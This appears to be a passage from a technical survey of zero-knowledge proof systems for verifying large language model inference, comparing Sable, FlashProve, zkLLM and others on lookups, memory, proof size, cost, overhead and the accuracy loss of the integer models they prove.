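For 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg counts 1.08 × 10¹¹ lookups, which is about 26 million per token, or one for roughly every 1,200 multiplications by weights. About 40% of the lookups come from the feed-forward part of each layer, which follows attention and has 27,648 intermediate values per token that need six lookups each. Attention weights account for another 21%, and nearly all the rest come from rounding elsewhere in the layer. The total doesn't depend on the text, because the prover checks every value whatever it is. A passage from Wikipedia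 and a list of random tokens needed the same number of lookups.

Committing to the values also takes computation. Sable arranges them in columns of up to 2²³ numbers and treats each column as the coefficients of a polynomial. It evaluates each polynomial at twice as many points as there are coefficients and hashes the results into a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes whose top levels fix everything below them. The redundancy from the extra points means that a verifier can detect a column that isn't a valid encoding by checking a few random places.

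Before building the prover, Solberg estimated how long proving would take from the hardware's speed. For an H100 GPU, the estimate was about 0.23 nanoseconds per committed value, 0.15 per lookup and 0.055 per term in a constraint. The predicted number of committed values was within 5% of the actual number, but proving on a comparable GPU took 1.6 to 2.5 times as long as predicted.

Part of the difference is waiting time, which such an estimate leaves out. Each round of sumcheck needs a random number that comes from hashing the previous round's message, so the rounds cannot run in parallel. A layer has about 3,800 rounds too small to use more than a tiny fraction of the GPU, and each takes 12 to 18 microseconds however little data it handles. The waiting time matters less for longer sequences, which is why the estimate was closest at 16,384 tokens.

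### Adding up the lookups

LogUp, the fraction-based lookup argument, compares a sum over the looked-up values with a sum over the table. The first sum, of the fractions 1/(X + aᵢ), is the logarithmic derivative of the product (X + a₁)(X + a₂)…(X + a_N), which is the product's derivative divided by the product itself.

The prover carries out the argument in these steps.

1. It commits to all the looked-up values and to a count for every row of the table.
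2. A hash of these commitments determines the random X. The order is essential, because a prover that knew X first could choose false values that happen to satisfy the equation.
3. It adds the fractions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on up to a single fraction. To avoid divisions, it keeps numerators and denominators separate:

   n₀/q₀ + n₁/q₁ = (n₀q₁ + n₁q₀) / (q₀q₁).

4. It proves this tree of additions from the top down, with one sumcheck per level. The last one ends in a claim about the committed values at a random point.
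5. It does the same for the table, and the verifier compares the two totals.

The additions alone take about two multiplications per lookup. X comes from Sable's larger field, where one multiplication consists of 16 ordinary ones, so to look up a single 8-bit number, the prover needs about 32 ordinary multiplications for the tree and more for the sumchecks that prove it.

Lookups of a forbidden value such as 4 cancel out if there are p of them, because the derivative of (X + 4)ᵖ is p(X + 4)ᵖ⁻¹, which is zero modulo p. This cannot happen if there are fewer than p lookups in total.

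Even a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens makes 50p lookups. With at most 2³⁰ lookups per group, it needs 103 groups, and a proof for 16,384 tokens needs 726. The prover must fix the division into groups before it learns X. It then combines the groups' lists of counts with random factors, so it goes through the table only once. The extra lists are a moderate burden, because the table has 2²⁶ rows and a full group therefore adds one committed count for every 16 lookups.

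### Memory

All the intermediate values must be available when the prover needs them, and many systems run out of memory long before proving time becomes the obstacle. *NanoZK* reports that EZKL, a framework that compiles trained models into constraints, ran out of memory during compilation on a machine with 64 GB. The paper is inconsistent about the size at which this happened. Its text says just above width 64 for the feed-forward part and 16 for attention, but a figure says width 512. NanoZK's own proof of a complete transformer layer exceeded 64 GB at width 256, a third of the width of the smallest GPT-2.

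More memory doesn't help much with constraint systems of this kind. In *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 768 GiB of memory but still had to shrink a one-layer transformer to vectors of 32 numbers before another framework, also named zkml, could prove it. Memory also limited Yoon and colleagues, who could run complete proofs with DeepProve only for GPT-2 models.

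A Sable proof for 16,384 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B has about 6 × 10¹¹ committed values. At four bytes each, they take 2.4 terabytes, but Solberg's machine had 96 GB of memory on the GPU and 214 GB outside it. The prover has to go through the whole model before it can prove the first lookup, because X depends on the commitments of all layers. It therefore can't finish one layer and discard its values before going on to the next.

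Solberg's solution is to compute the values three times. In the first pass, the prover runs the model forwards, commits to each layer's values and then deletes them. It keeps only the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, about 0.4 GB per layer at this length. Once it has X, it goes through the layers backwards, recomputing each layer's values from the saved vectors. The sumchecks reduce a claim about a layer's output to a claim about its input, which is the previous layer's output. At the end, the prover computes the values a third time to reveal those at the places the verifier samples.

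Recomputation takes little time compared with the rest of the proof, but removing two rounds of it from an earlier version cut proving time by between 8% and 12.5%. GPU memory use peaked at 72 GiB for 16,384 tokens. The values of one layer still have to fit in GPU memory, and a sequence of 32,768 tokens was too long.

NanoZK instead proves each layer separately. The proofs of neighbouring layers share a commitment to the vectors passed between those layers, so a prover can work on one layer at a time or on several in parallel. This lowers peak memory by a factor equal to the number of layers, but the failure at width 256 occurred within a single layer.

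### Long sequences

Most of the prover's work grows in proportion to the number of tokens, except in attention. There, each token has a score for itself and every token before it, so the number of scores grows with the square of the sequence length. Sumcheck handles the matrix product that computes the scores, but the prover must also look up the exponential of each score and commit to the result.

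Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers with 40 attention heads each, so it needs about 22 billion such lookups for 4,096 tokens, or 21% of all its lookups. For 16,384 tokens it needs about 346 billion, or 48%. Total lookups per token rise from 26 million to 44 million.

In Solberg's timings, one sequence of 16,384 tokens took 1.57 times as long to prove as four sequences of 4,096 tokens in a single proof, although the total number of tokens was the same. Some recent models use sliding-window attention in most layers, where each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. Solberg expects this to remove most of the score lookups.

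### Why fewer bits save little

On ordinary hardware, 8-bit numbers take half as much memory as 16-bit numbers, and GPUs can multiply the 8-bit numbers faster. In a proof, however, a number of either size takes up one field element, and the prover does nearly the same work for both sizes.

Yoon and colleagues tested this by running DeepProve on GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large at different precisions. Changing the number of bits in the weights or activations hardly affected proving time. As long as no value overflows the field, the proof has the same number of operations and lookups. The bit-width changes some range checks, but these were too small a part of the total to affect proving time much.

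They then varied the size of the tables for GeLU and for the exponential in softmax, using GPT-2 Small. The proof took 102.65 seconds with 16-bit tables and 104.75 seconds with 8-bit tables, which have 256 times fewer rows. The time spent on work that depends on the tables fell from 1.325 to 0.483 seconds, but this drop is less than 1% of the total. With 24-bit tables, the proof took 265.54 seconds, 2.6 times as long as with 16-bit tables.

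The number of direct lookups was 0.823 million in every case, since it depends only on how many exponentials and GeLUs the model computes. A 16-bit table has far fewer rows than that, but a 24-bit table has about 20 rows for every lookup, and the prover has to process every row even if it uses only a few.

Whether a large table dominates the proof therefore depends on the size of the model. Sable's table is four times as large as a 24-bit table, but even with a separate list of counts for each group, there are about 16 lookups for every count. A table that dominates the proof of GPT-2 Small would add relatively little to a proof of a model with 32 billion parameters.

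Proving takes substantially more work at higher precision when the extra bits change the structure of the proof, which can happen because values overflow the field or because additional roundings are needed. Solberg estimates that using 12-bit instead of 8-bit queries and keys would make proofs 30% to 68% longer, because every attention score would then need its own rounding. Lowering the precision of a model that already fits in its field mostly loses accuracy without reducing the work of proving.

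### Redundant checks

Removing checks that other checks already imply also reduces the work. Frameworks such as EZKL build a proof from ready-made pieces, one for each operation, and each piece contains every check it might need on its own. For example, a ReLU may come with a proof that its output lies between 0 and some limit, and the next layer may check the same number against a smaller limit, which makes the first check redundant.

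Removing such a check can let a dishonest prover forge a result. Suppose a circuit requires that x + y = 10 and checks that x and y both lie between 0 and 10. Each range check follows from the other and the equation, so the circuit can drop either one. If it dropped both, x could be −5 and y could be 15. Xue and colleagues' tool records which constraints each fact follows from, and it removes a check only if the remaining constraints still imply it.

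In tests on small networks from EZKL and zkml, including image classifiers, recurrent networks and a one-layer transformer, the tool removed 25.5% of the constraints and shortened proving time by 33.4% on average. The largest reduction in proving time was 72.8%, for the transformer in EZKL.

The percentage of constraints removed is only loosely related to the percentage by which the proof speeds up. In EZKL, the tool removed 12.9% of the constraints of a simple recurrent network, and the proof became 62.9% faster. It removed 12.1% of those of a GRU, a more elaborate recurrent network, and the proof became 1.1% faster. Both frameworks lay out their values in a large grid, and the prover commits to whole columns whose length is a power of two, so deleting a few entries doesn't reduce the prover's work if the column stays. In the simple recurrent network, the removals made 62% of the columns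 unnecessary.

Systems designed by hand probably have less to gain. Sable already leaves out some checks for the same reason. Its SiLU table, for instance, accepts only inputs within a certain range, so a successful lookup also proves the bound that the preceding rounding needs.

### Prover time, proof size and verifier time

Designers can often make a proof smaller or easier to check by giving the prover more to do. The largest part of a Sable proof is the samples that show the commitments are valid. The verifier sees four numbers from every column at each of 153 random places. A proof for 4,096 tokens has about 32,600 columns, so the samples take up 76 MiB of the proof's 134.8 MiB.

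The number of samples depends on the redundancy of the encoding. When the prover evaluates each polynomial at twice as many points as there are values, an invalid commitment has a chance of about 0.72 of passing each sample, according to Solberg's analysis, and 153 samples reduce this to 2⁻⁷³. A cheating prover also has to solve a puzzle that takes about a billion hashes for every attempt, which contributes a further factor of 2⁻³⁰. With four times as many points as values, the chance per sample would be about 0.51, and 76 samples would be enough. The samples would take up half the space, but the prover would have twice as much data to encode and hash.

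Because every sample includes a number from every column, a few long columns produce a smaller proof than many short ones. Solberg reduced the number of columns from about 84,800 to 32,600 by packing small sets of values together, which required padding that increased the number of committed values by 2.5%. This and several other changes cut the proof from 360 MiB to about 135 MiB. Proving time initially rose from 101 to 108 seconds, partly because Solberg also tightened the security bounds, but later improvements brought it below 101 seconds.

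Commitments based on elliptic curves lead to much smaller proofs. The prover multiplies a fixed point on the curve by each value and adds up the results, so a single point of about 64 bytes can represent a whole column. *NanoZK* uses such commitments and needs about 83 KB for a 12-layer model. It lists proofs of 101 KB for zkGPT and 126 KB for zkLLM. However, each committed value requires many multiplications of 255-bit numbers, whereas Sable encodes and hashes a 31-bit number.

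A short proof isn't necessarily quick to check. When the width in NanoZK increased from 16 to 256, the proof for one layer only grew from 5.2 to 5.8 KB, but the time to verify its attention part rose from 13 milliseconds to 3.4 seconds, because the verifier has to combine a list of curve points that grows with the circuit. Checking 12 such layers one after another took 41 seconds. Sable's verifier, also on a single CPU core, needed 19 seconds for a model with 32 billion parameters, and Solberg expects a fully compiled version to take a few seconds. For FlashProve, whose proofs are about 18.8 MB, *Maverick* (2026) cites 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and about 21 seconds to verify it. Maverick's own verification-only mode moves the work to the client, which checks the results as they arrive, while the server only runs the inference.

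Recursion could give the client both a small proof and a quick check. The prover runs the verifier and then produces a second, much smaller proof that the verifier accepted. The client only checks the second proof. The work needed to produce it depends on how much the first verifier computes, which in Sable is mainly 4.2 million calls to the core function of its hash. Solberg has built and tested the circuit for these calls and estimates that they would add about 6% to the proving time. The circuits for the verifier's remaining arithmetic don't exist yet, so Sable's clients still have to download the full proof.

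## Which models have been proved, and at what price

In 2024, zkLLM proved an inference of a model with 13 billion parameters. In November 2026, FlashProve did the same for a model with 400 billion. The larger model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the computation per token grew much less than the parameter count. Most of the progress has been in speed. The fastest provers now take about a sixtieth of the time per parameter and token that zkLLM took.

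### The first proofs of language models

The earliest systems proved small image classifiers. zkCNN, from 2021, applied sumcheck to convolutional networks. ZKML (2024) and EZKL compiled trained models into circuits for Halo2, an existing proof system. This works for many kinds of network but takes a lot of memory.

Sun and colleagues got much further with zkLLM by using sumcheck for the matrix products. According to Solberg, zkLLM's largest reported run covers 2,048 tokens of LLaMA-2-13B and takes 803 seconds on an A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory. Committing to the weights takes another 986 seconds, but only once per model.

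zkGPT (2025) went back to a small model and ordinary processors. It proves GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core CPU, and Qu and colleagues give a time of 15.8 seconds for zkLLM on the same model. Solberg notes that they don't state the number of tokens. Without it, nobody can compare the result with other systems, because proving time grows at least in proportion to the length of the text.

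Some published figures are even harder to interpret. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a review of such numbers, cites a 2025 preprint that gives 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on one CPU core but doesn't describe the experimental setup. At that rate, 2,048 tokens would take about three and a half days.

In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) wrote that existing provers still needed hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. They proposed checking a sample of the computation instead of proving all of it.

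### Larger models on a single GPU

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, a company that develops proof systems. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model from Meta. In such a model, a layer can contain many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Maverick has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only 16.15 billion for each token. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, explains that the prover's work grows with the number of parameters used per token.

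The prover starts from a public 4-bit version of the weights. At that precision, 400 billion weights take up 200 GB, more than the 80 GB of memory on an H100 GPU, so FlashProve keeps them in the computer's main memory and passes them through the GPU in segments the size of a layer. This requires about 290 GB of main memory, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

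FlashProve proves more tokens per second when it batches requests. Razzaq quotes the project's performance guide, which gives 17.41 tokens per second for a single request. A request has at most 1,024 tokens, so a full one takes 59 seconds. In batches of 24, the rate rises to 111.23 tokens per second. This cuts the GPU time per full request from 59 seconds to about 9, but every client waits 221 to 226 seconds for a proof. Batches of 64 reach 123.31 tokens per second but are unreliable on GPUs with 80 GB, according to the guide.

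Sable proves models with fewer total parameters, but two of them are dense, so every token uses all the weights in every layer. Qwen2.5-32B has 32.5 billion parameters, so each token takes about twice as many multiplications by weights as in Maverick. Solberg ran all the tests on one RTX PRO 6000, a GPU with 96 GB of memory. The verification times are for one CPU core.

| Model | Sequences × tokens | Proving time | Proof size | Verification |
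|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 × 4,096 | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | 253.1 s | 239.0 MiB | 26.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1 × 16,384 | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 × 4,096 | 121.8 s | 165.1 MiB | 26.5 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 × 4,096 | 485.7 s | 298.0 MiB | 36.2 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 1 × 16,384 | 668.7 s | 476.7 MiB | 55.8 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 × 4,096 | 84.7 s | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s |
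| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 × 4,096 | 181.9 s | 152.6 MiB | 23.0 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 × 16,384 | 265.7 s | 219.5 MiB | 29.5 s |

Qwen3-32B is about as large as Qwen2.5-32B but has 64 attention heads per layer instead of 40, so it has more attention scores to prove. This explains only part of the difference in time, and Solberg could not explain the rest for the run with four sequences.

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts per layer, and each token uses eight of them. The prover only has to prove the computation of those eight, but it must also show that the router gave them the highest scores, because otherwise a provider could send every token to any experts it chose.

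These times are for a prover that is already running, and they exclude the commitment to the weights. On a new machine, the first proof took 1,530 seconds, mostly because the software was compiling its GPU programs.

At least two other projects have worked on models of this kind. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, Wang (2025) translated DeepSeek into a form that a zero-knowledge proof can cover. Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, published early results for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. According to noze, Attestable limits the text to 16,000 tokens and quantizes the matrix products to integers, and it describes both restrictions as temporary.

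### How much of a reply a proof covers

A proof of one pass through the network verifies the scores for the next token, but a client usually wants a whole reply verified. Proving each token separately would repeat nearly all the work every time, because each pass also processes all the preceding text.

Gailly and colleagues designed DeepProve to prove every token generated for a prompt, whereas earlier work mostly proved only a single step. The advance is more in what the client learns than in the size of the model. The largest models Yoon and colleagues could prove completely with DeepProve were from the GPT-2 family.

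Sable also covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the stopping rule. These checks add little work to proving the pass through the network. For 4,096 tokens, a proof with random sampling needs 304 more lookups than one with greedy decoding, on top of 108 billion, and the time doesn't change measurably.

FlashProve proves much less of the reply by default. Each proof checks one token, the one that greedy decoding would pick after a window of 1,024 tokens. Its rate of 111 tokens per second counts all the tokens in the window, so it checks only about one reply token every nine seconds. If every proof took as long as one for a full window, proving each token of a 500-token reply would take 78 minutes of GPU time, and the client would have to download 9.4 GB.

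FlashProve has an optional mode that checks every token of a stored reply in one proof, but with a looser criterion than greedy choice. A strict criterion would probably reject many replies from honest providers, since the integer model's highest-scoring token sometimes differs from the one the served model produced. The looser criterion gives a dishonest provider some freedom to choose among acceptable tokens. Neither mode checks random sampling or whether the provider cut the reply short.

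Unlike Sable, however, FlashProve and zkLLM hide the weights. A fair comparison would need a zero-knowledge system that covers whole replies at this scale. Solberg lists the techniques for adding zero knowledge to Sable but has not built that version, so the effect of adding it on proving time is unknown.

FlashProve produces a separate proof for each of the 24 requests in its batch, while Sable produces one proof for all four sequences. Checking Sable's proof requires all four prompts and replies, so it suits requests from a single client, or an auditor who may read everything, but not four customers who want privacy from each other.

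### Price and overhead

Solberg calculates prices from a GPU rental rate of $2.50 an hour. At that rate, a proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B costs 6.4 cents, and one for 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents. Putting four sequences of 4,096 tokens in one proof lowers the price to 4.4 cents per sequence. These prices work out to about $11 to $17 per million tokens, counting both prompt and reply.

If an H100 cost the same per hour, FlashProve's batches of 24 would cost about $6 per million tokens. This figure has the same weakness as the rate of 111 tokens per second, because by default the client pays for the whole window but gets a guarantee about only one token.

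Overhead is proving time divided by ordinary inference time, so it depends heavily on what counts as ordinary inference. Solberg wrote a serving program that runs Sable's integer model exactly. The program takes 1.86 seconds for a 4,096-token sequence that ends in 16 generated tokens, and the proof takes 50 times as long. For the longest sequence, the overhead falls to 41 times.

SGLang, a widely used serving program, handles the same request in about 1.06 seconds when it runs the model in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The overhead factor relative to that time is about 90. SGLang spends 0.46 seconds processing the prompt and the rest generating the reply, so the factor would be close to 200 if the client wanted only a single token.

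The ratio of proving time to inference time is much lower for long replies. A model processes a whole prompt in one pass but needs a separate pass for each token it generates, which uses the GPU less efficiently. The prover treats both kinds of token the same way. Suppose a 4,096-token sequence is half prompt and half reply. When Solberg's engine serves 32 requests at once, it generates 428.5 tokens per second, so the reply would take about 4.8 seconds of GPU time and the prompt about 0.6. The proof would still take about 92 seconds, or 17 times as long as inference instead of 50.

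Solberg also reports a factor of only 17 for short requests to Qwen3-30B-A3B, but mostly because the baseline is slow. The engine takes 201 milliseconds to generate a token with this model, compared with 38 milliseconds with Qwen3-32B, because it runs the experts inefficiently when it has only one token to process. The proof takes 41 times as long as processing the prompt.

FlashProve's baseline is vLLM, another common serving program, running Maverick in FP8 on eight H100s. Pogorelec reports an overhead of about 72 per GPU, rising to 94 at the heaviest load tested. The overhead rises because ordinary serving becomes more efficient under heavy load, when it can process more requests together. A company proving all its traffic would need roughly 70 to 95 additional GPUs for every one that serves customers.

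Faster hardware alone won't remove this factor, because a GPU that runs the prover twice as fast will probably also run the model faster. Each proof would take less time, but the ratio would stay roughly the same. Reducing the ratio requires a prover that does less work per lookup and per committed value, or a model that needs fewer lookups and committed values. A provider with spare capacity could still accept a factor of 70 if only some replies need a proof. Proving one request in a hundred would increase total GPU time by about 70%.

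### Time per parameter and token

The runs above differ in model size and in the length of the text. A common way to compare them is to divide the proving time by both. For zkLLM, this gives

803 s ÷ (13 × 10⁹ parameters × 2,048 tokens) ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹ s,

or about 30 picoseconds per parameter and token. The division makes sense because both the multiplications in ordinary inference and the number of intermediate values tend to grow with model size, although they don't grow at the same rate.

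For a mixture of experts, the table gives two results, one divided by the parameters that a token uses (the active parameters) and one divided by all the parameters. Solberg calculated the active-parameter figures, except the one for a single FlashProve request, which follows from the rate of 17.41 tokens per second.

| System and model | Tokens | Picoseconds per active parameter and token | Picoseconds per total parameter and token |
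|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, LLaMA-2-13B | 2,048 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| FlashProve, Maverick | 1,024 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| FlashProve, Maverick | 24 × 1,024 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4 × 4,096 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 6.27 | 0.68 |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 × 4,096 | 3.36 | 0.36 |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16,384 | 4.91 | 0.53 |

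FlashProve is about 54 times as fast as zkLLM by active parameters, which puts it in the same range as Sable's proofs of a dense model. Comparing total parameters makes it appear more than a thousand times as fast, but that is misleading because most of Maverick's parameters take no part in processing any given token.

Active parameters aren't a perfect measure of proving time either. For one sequence of 4,096 tokens, Sable takes about nine times as long per active parameter to prove Qwen3-30B-A3B as to prove Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg attributes this partly to attention, which doesn't shrink when a token uses fewer experts, and partly to the commitment, which covers all 30.5 billion weights. Proving several sequences together spreads the work on the weights across them, which helps more when each token uses few of the weights.

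Part of the improvement over zkLLM comes from better hardware. Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many arithmetic cores as the A100 and runs at a higher clock speed. Sable's dense proofs take 40 to 64 times less time per parameter and token than zkLLM's, and dividing by 3.5 leaves a factor of 11 to 18. The correction is rough because some parts of a proof depend more on memory speed than on the number of cores. Sable also doesn't hide the weights, and it uses a 31-bit field, while zkLLM multiplies 255-bit numbers. FlashProve is a better test of whether zero-knowledge proofs have become faster, and it also improves on zkLLM by far more than the change of GPU would suggest.

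The work per token also depends on the length of the text. Attention is a small part of the work at FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, but about half of Sable's work at 16,384. A per-token figure from a short test is therefore of little use for estimating the work for long documents.

None of these figures includes the initial commitment. FlashProve needs 2,324 seconds, or 39 minutes, to commit to Maverick. For a single proof, the commitment takes about 40 times as long as the proof itself. A busy service can spread that time over so many requests that it adds almost nothing to each, but one commitment covers at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests in batches of 24. The limit probably exists because every proof reveals a few encoded weights, and the random values that hide them can protect only a certain number. Sable's commitment has no such limit because it doesn't hide anything.

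### Downloading and checking a proof

A FlashProve proof is 18.78 MB, and the client also downloads about 6.5 MB once per commitment. Over a 100 Mbps connection, the proof downloads in about 1.5 seconds, while Sable's smallest proof for Qwen2.5-32B takes 11 seconds. A reply's text is only a few kilobytes, so sending a proof from either system with every reply would increase a chat service's traffic several thousandfold. For this reason, Solberg describes Sable's output as a proof for auditors.

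Recursion could make such proofs much smaller. Wang's framework composes proofs recursively and produces proofs of constant size. It doesn't need a trusted setup, in which somebody has to generate secret values and then destroy them. Sable and FlashProve don't need one either, but their proofs grow to many megabytes for large models.

For a request of 1,024 tokens, checking a FlashProve proof takes 21 seconds on one CPU thread and 17 seconds on 24 threads, so using more threads helps little. Sable's verifier takes 18.8 seconds for 4,096 tokens. Its compiled part accounts for only 1.3 seconds, and running Python code takes most of the rest. Neither verifier needs a GPU.

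Clients also have to trust the verifier program. FlashProve comes with two verifiers, one in C++ for regular use and a slower one in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. The developers used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, and that the Lean verifier accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The C++ verifier gave the same answer as the Lean verifier on every test proof.

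Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise an exact match between the paper, the protocol in Lean and the code that runs, so somebody still has to read the formal statements and compare them. None of the prover is formally verified. A mistake in it cannot make a correct verifier accept a false statement, because soundness holds whatever the prover does. But it could reveal the weights, because hiding them depends on the prover using its random numbers correctly.

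### Long texts and closed models

A limit of 1,024 tokens is enough for a short question and answer but not for a long document, a program or an extended conversation. Sable's limit on Solberg's machine is higher but less than 32,768 tokens, well below the 100,000 or more that many current models accept. Eight sequences of 4,096 tokens in one proof also exceeded the GPU's memory.

More memory would allow longer texts, but attention would then account for most of the proving work. At 131,072 tokens, Qwen2.5-32B would need about 25 trillion lookups, 34 times as many as at 16,384. If the proving time grew by the same factor, one proof would take 3.8 hours and cost about $9.50. Splitting the work among several GPUs could shorten the proving time without lowering the cost much.

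All the models with proving times in this comparison have public weights, so anyone with the hardware can run the prover. For a closed model, only the company that holds the weights can produce a proof. FlashProve keeps the weights secret, which removes one technical obstacle to such proofs, but Anthropic demonstrated it on Meta's Maverick rather than one of its own Claude models.

Providers may still have to reveal other secrets. To specify the computation being proved, these systems give the verifier the number of layers and their sizes, which many companies don't publish. Sable's client also needs the entire token sequence, including any instructions the provider puts before the user's prompt. Solberg's verifier rejects a proof with a hidden prefix, because the prefix changes the statement being proved. A commercial service with a confidential system prompt would therefore need a protocol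 that commits to the prompt without revealing it.

Companies could use proofs internally before they offer them to customers. Razzaq lists detecting tampered inference servers among the applications Anthropic proposes. In that case, the company that owns the weights also checks the proofs, so it doesn't have to reveal the architecture or the system prompt to anyone. An outside evaluator would need more cooperation from the company. If the company published one commitment and supplied proofs both during and after the evaluation, the evaluator could confirm that customers were getting replies from the weights it had tested.

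## How far the integer model departs from the original

A proof covers the integer version of a model, which sometimes predicts a different next token from the original. In Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, this happens at about one position in seven. That version still scores almost as well as the original on tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

### Perplexity and token agreement

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an existing text. At each position i, the model gives some probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next. Over N positions, the perplexity is

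exp(−(1/N) · Σᵢ ln pᵢ).

Solberg measured a perplexity of 5.151 for Qwen2.5-32B in bf16 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and 5.580 for the integer version, which is 8.3% higher. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/5 would have a perplexity of 5. The geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens is about 7.7% lower for the integer version.

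Token agreement is the share of positions at which two models assign the highest probability to the same next token. Both models receive the original text up to each position, so a disagreement at one position doesn't affect the next.

Perplexity and agreement between the models detect different kinds of error. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40 and rounding swaps them, the models disagree, but perplexity hardly changes because each probability has moved by only 0.01. If rounding lowers the correct token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, perplexity rises but the models still agree.

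### Three models in Sable

Solberg cut the WikiText-2 test text into 145 windows of 2,048 tokens, which gave 296,815 predictions. The comparison also includes two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest score. GSM8K has 1,319 arithmetic word problems. The model writes out a solution to each with greedy decoding, and only the final number counts.

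For comparison, the table includes two 8-bit schemes that are already in use, FP8 and SmoothQuant. FP8 uses floating-point numbers and SmoothQuant uses integers.

| Model | Version | Perplexity | Above bf16 | Agreement with bf16 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | bf16 | 5.151 | | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | 5.186 | 0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | SmoothQuant | 5.231 | 1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
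| | Sable | 5.580 | 8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | bf16 | 7.444 | | | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | 7.480 | 0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
| | SmoothQuant | 7.572 | 1.7% | 92.4% | 81.8% | 94.2% |
| | Sable | 7.933 | 6.6% | 82.4% | 80.4% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | bf16 | 8.455 | | | 79.6% | 92.7% |
| | FP8 | 8.484 | 0.3% | 95.9% | 79.3% | 92.2% |
| | SmoothQuant | 8.425 | −0.4% | 95.5% | 79.5% | 92.1% |
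| | Sable | 8.618 | 1.9% | 88.7% | 78.0% | 91.4% |

All the reduced versions use 8-bit weights and 8-bit inputs to the matrix products, so 8-bit numbers alone don't explain Sable's larger loss. The differences in perplexity for Qwen2.5-32B are also well outside the statistical uncertainty, with 95% intervals of 7.3% to 9.5% for Sable's increase and 1.4% to 1.8% for SmoothQuant's.

Some disagreement with the original model is normal even without a proof. A provider that switches Qwen2.5-32B from bf16 to FP8 changes the most likely token at 4.5% of positions.

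### Why the benchmark scores stay high

Many of the changed tokens are no worse than the ones they replace. On WikiText-2, the bf16 model's most likely token is the correct next token at 62.0% of positions, compared with 60.4% for the integer model. The two models disagree at 13.7% of positions, but accuracy falls by only 1.6 percentage points. In the remaining disagreements, either both models are wrong or the integer model's newly correct predictions offset the ones it lost.

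Most changes in a model's outputs also don't affect its benchmark scores. An MMLU answer depends only on which of four letters has the highest score, and the winning letter is usually far ahead. In bf16, the median gap between the best and second-best letter in Qwen2.5-32B is 8.3 nats, so the best letter is about 4,000 times as probable as the second. The integer model's typical error in this gap is around 2 nats, or a factor of about 7, so it seldom changes the answer.

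The Qwen3 models have smaller median gaps, at 5.6 and 5.8 nats, so errors of the same size change more of their answers. This helps explain why Qwen3-30B-A3B loses slightly more on MMLU than Qwen2.5-32B, although its perplexity rises much less. Solberg measured these gaps on every seventh question, using an earlier calibration of the two Qwen3 models.

A GSM8K solution can be worded differently and still reach the right number. Two models can also get the same score while solving different problems. With Qwen3-32B, the bf16 model solved 54 problems that the integer model got wrong, and the reverse happened on 31. The result changed on 85 problems, but the integer model's total was only 23 lower, a drop of 1.7 percentage points.

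### A change of answering style

The integer version of Qwen3-32B also more often opened a solution with a phrase such as "Okay, let's see..." and reasoned at length before giving a number. It did this in 527 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, compared with 92 for the bf16 model, 324 for SmoothQuant and 43 for FP8.

Most of the integer model's loss on GSM8K comes from this change. It got 94.2% of the problems right when it answered directly, close to the bf16 model's 94.6%, but only 89.2% when it used the longer style. Solberg allowed the Qwen3 models up to 1,024 tokens per solution instead of 256, because the shorter limit would have cut off many long answers before they reached a number.

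A user would notice this change, but it does not show up in perplexity or token agreement on Wikipedia articles. It may be less common in an ordinary chat service, because the test gave the models worked examples without the chat format they were trained on. Qwen3-30B-A3B never switched style under the same conditions.

### Where Sable loses accuracy

To find the cause of the loss, Solberg made individual steps of the integer model more precise and left the others unchanged. The table gives the share of the increase in log perplexity that each change removed. A negative number means the change made perplexity worse.

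| More precise step | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-bit queries and keys | 37% | 21% | 145% |
| Floating-point softmax | −2% | −6% | −35% |
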